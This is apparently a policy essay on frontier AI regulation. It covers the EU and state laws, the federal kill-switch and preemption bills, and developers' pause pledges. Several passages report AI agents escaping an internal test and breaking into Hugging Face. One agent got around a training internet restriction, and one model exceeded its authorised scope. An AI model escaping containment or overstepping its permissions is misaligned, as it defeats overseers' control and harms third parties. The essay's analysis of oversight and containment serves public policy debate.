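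The hospital could not enforce the duty to balance these interests, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over it. In a listed company, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after the company missed a revenue target.

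### What the law already requires

Several governments now impose safety duties on frontier developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Largest fine | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | Yes |
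| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under a voluntary code of practice for complying with these rules, a developer sets its own limit on systemic risk in advance and releases a model only if the risk stays within that limit. European officials can see the limit and object to it. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

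The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its previous year's revenue, which is lenient for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million. If the fine were based on its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was about $33 billion, it could reach about $1 billion.

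Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules. The delay gives them time to document work they did before the rules existed. But developers will have withdrawn some of these models by then. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 18 months before the deadline.

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. The law makes these large developers legally answerable for following their own published frameworks, but it doesn't set a level of safety. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. A developer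 that writes its own framework can avoid such disputes by keeping it vague.

Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured users sue. This duty did not exist when Megan Garcia's son died, but it covers the kind of failure she alleged.

The bill that New York's legislature originally passed banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later replaced most of the bill with language close to California's and dropped the ban. Under the ban, a court could have decided that a developer had accepted too much risk. The version that takes effect in January mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risk.

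Outside audits would show whether companies follow their own frameworks. Illinois will require them from 2028 under SB 315. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators, who are also considering mandatory audits, worry about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. A state could avoid that conflict of interest by assigning the auditor and billing the developer. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel that legislators must first define what an audit would measure.

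These laws would do little for the hospital in the invented case. California counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The hospital's €10 million loss is about 1% of the damage threshold. Unless a patient was hurt, the developer might not have to report the break-in.

### Models that nobody can recall

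Recalling a model works only if the developer or a cloud host controls every copy. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, hosts can delete the copies on their own servers, but a recall order won't remove the copy on a fraudster's laptop. By publishing the model, the developer therefore accepts the remaining risk for as long as anyone keeps a copy, including risks from tools and techniques that don't exist yet.

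The most useful duties for open models apply before release. A law could require developers to test an open model after trying to strip out its safeguards, since some users will try this too. It could also require them to offer the model through their own servers for a few months first, while they can still switch it off. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

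After release, a law can still require the developer to report accidents, warn users about newly discovered dangers and publish a safer version. It can also impose duties on people who modify the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the original developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards usually takes far less, so a fraudster or a careless start-up could do it without taking on those duties.

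A slower release would also give defenders time to prepare. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If a closed model shows in January that it has a new ability to break into computers, hospitals should expect an open model with the same ability by about May. Governments could use those four months to warn hospitals and help them fix the weaknesses the closed model found.

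### Bills in Congress

No federal statute imposes comparable duties on frontier developers. Congress has several proposals apart from the liability bills.

| Proposal | Main duty or power | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Disclosure of risks, outside audits, incident reports | Would block new state duties in these areas; a November revision would keep stronger ones | Introduced in July; revised text not released |
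| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | Not a preemption bill | In a House committee |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge could halt a model at the Commerce Department's request | Would override some | Shared privately with members of Congress |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers would owe a duty of care, and the government could block a release | Would override state AI laws | No published text when Reuters described it in September |

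#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan based the FRONTIER Act on a much longer draft they had published in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), that draft would have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. It set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit duties and the broadest limits on state laws would have expired after three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

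The bill they introduced in July would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The July text might have blocked Illinois's audits before they could begin in 2028, while the November version would allow them if they were stricter than the federal ones.

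The new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A free open model would probably earn less than that, so the bill could fail to cover the models that are hardest to shut down.

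Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system that the company offers to third parties. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, and one of the models was unreleased. The testing exception makes sense for dangerous behaviour that stays inside a test, but Congress could stop it from applying once an agent reaches someone else's computer.

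A developer that defied an emergency shutdown order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue was about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine would take about 11% of it and leave the company with a strong reason to keep a profitable model running. A court order would be harder to ignore.

#### Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and that it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC. Outside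 evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

Baker Botts, a law firm, observes that no recently disclosed incident has caused that much damage. But the draft is about risk, so the government would not have to wait for a disaster before acting. A judge would still need to know how likely the disaster must be. If evaluators saw a 2% chance that a model would help someone kill thousands of people, the company's lawyers would argue that such an unlikely harm is not foreseeable.

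The threshold resembles the one in California's law and in the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, so it is not unusually lax. But the procedure favours developers, because the government would have to prove its case to a judge before it could stop a model. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes the Senate negotiators' plan, under which the government could block a release and the company could then challenge the decision in court. The order matters if a dangerous model could spread while the judge was reading the evidence.

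Any of these proposals could change when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, so John Thune and Ted Cruz, two of the three senators running the talks, will lose control of the Senate's agenda. Lieu wants the current Congress to pass his bill. At a conference on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

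### Who pays for holding back

While legislators debate the rules, developers decide for themselves when to slow down. A developer that delays a model loses revenue and still pays rent on its computers, but much of the safety benefit goes to people who pay nothing for it.

A three-month delay in releasing new models could cost Anthropic up to about $7.6 billion in revenue. Yeni Şafak reports that the company's quarterly revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026 and that over 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. The estimate assumes that revenue would otherwise have grown another 45%, but that the delay kept it at about $17 billion. It is a rough upper limit because existing models would produce some of that growth.

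Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases. The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic would now pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

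OpenAI has paused work on its own initiative, though only after something went wrong. In August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume them once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters later reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

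These pauses are better evidence than a policy document, because OpenAI gave up time and revenue. But OpenAI decided when each pause began and what would end it. In August it restarted its largest run, and the next escape came less than a month later. Outsiders could not check whether its confidence in September was better founded than it had been in August.

#### The pledges of September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers on the speed of progress, and cooperation among countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he said Meta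 had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

An embedded evaluator could close much of the gap in OpenAI's case by telling the public, or at least a regulator, whether the new safeguards worked, if the evaluator's terms allow it. An evaluator who is allowed to read every test result but not to publish anything or object to a release would add little to what the company's own staff already do.

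On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it directly. A company that breaks it might still face a claim that it deceived customers about safety. Such a claim is part of California's case against OpenAI. This legal risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

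Four weeks later, by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told prospective investors that it would host embedded evaluators but would slow the pace of development only if the rest of the industry did too. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. It also says it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. CBS News reports that the company admitted models could develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. An investor might reasonably conclude that Anthropic would prefer to slow down but plans not to.

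Safety research also uses computers that a developer could use to train its next model. The Indian Express reports that 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety. One week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose what to count as safety. A monthly figure from every developer, under a common definition, would show which developers were putting resources into prevention.

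### Acting alone and acting together

In a June 2026 post, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, provided that other leading developers agreed and there was a means of enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Anthropic warned that a company or country that continues while the others pause may take the lead. It compared the problem to nuclear arms control but noted that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, according to 杨's *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发* ("High computing costs are the main reason for the IPO, and Anthropic calls for a global pause in frontier AI research").

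Memorandum replies that every participant in every arms race has used the same reasoning. The reasoning can still be right, since a country that disarms alone can be conquered. But it assumes that rivals are close behind, that they are less careful and that they would not follow. Developers usually assert all three, and they profit if people believe them.

OpenAI's experience is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of pausing. It paused in August and still began releasing its flagship model to a limited set of customers on 3 September. It evidently kept its place at the frontier despite losing a few weeks. A year-long pause would be different, and if the most careful developer dropped out, its less careful rivals would take its customers.

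Anthropic's condition that it must be in the lead also means that, if its competitors adopted the same policy, none would pause in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to skip tests. Suppose three developers with this policy are within a few weeks of each other, and each thinks its next model could cause a catastrophe. None has a meaningful lead, so the policy permits all three to continue.

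A better pledge would specify which rivals must also stop, what evidence would show that they had, and how long the developer would then wait. If all three developers made that pledge, each could stop, knowing that the others had to stop too. With vague conditions, each could say that the others had not done enough. Governments would probably have to help, because competitors who agree to delay their products can break antitrust law and a pledge among American companies does not bind a Chinese one.

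The case for waiting applies only to long pauses. Rivals' carelessness does not excuse a developer from duties it can meet without giving up its place at the frontier, which include containing its agents better, reporting an intrusion promptly and compensating the organisation its model broke into. They also include stopping a particular test or training run after an escape, as OpenAI did.

For a longer pause, evaluators embedded in each company could help verify compliance, as satellites did for arms control. They could confirm that a large training run had stopped without revealing how the model worked. The September pledges would have to allow them to tell the other developers that the run had stopped.
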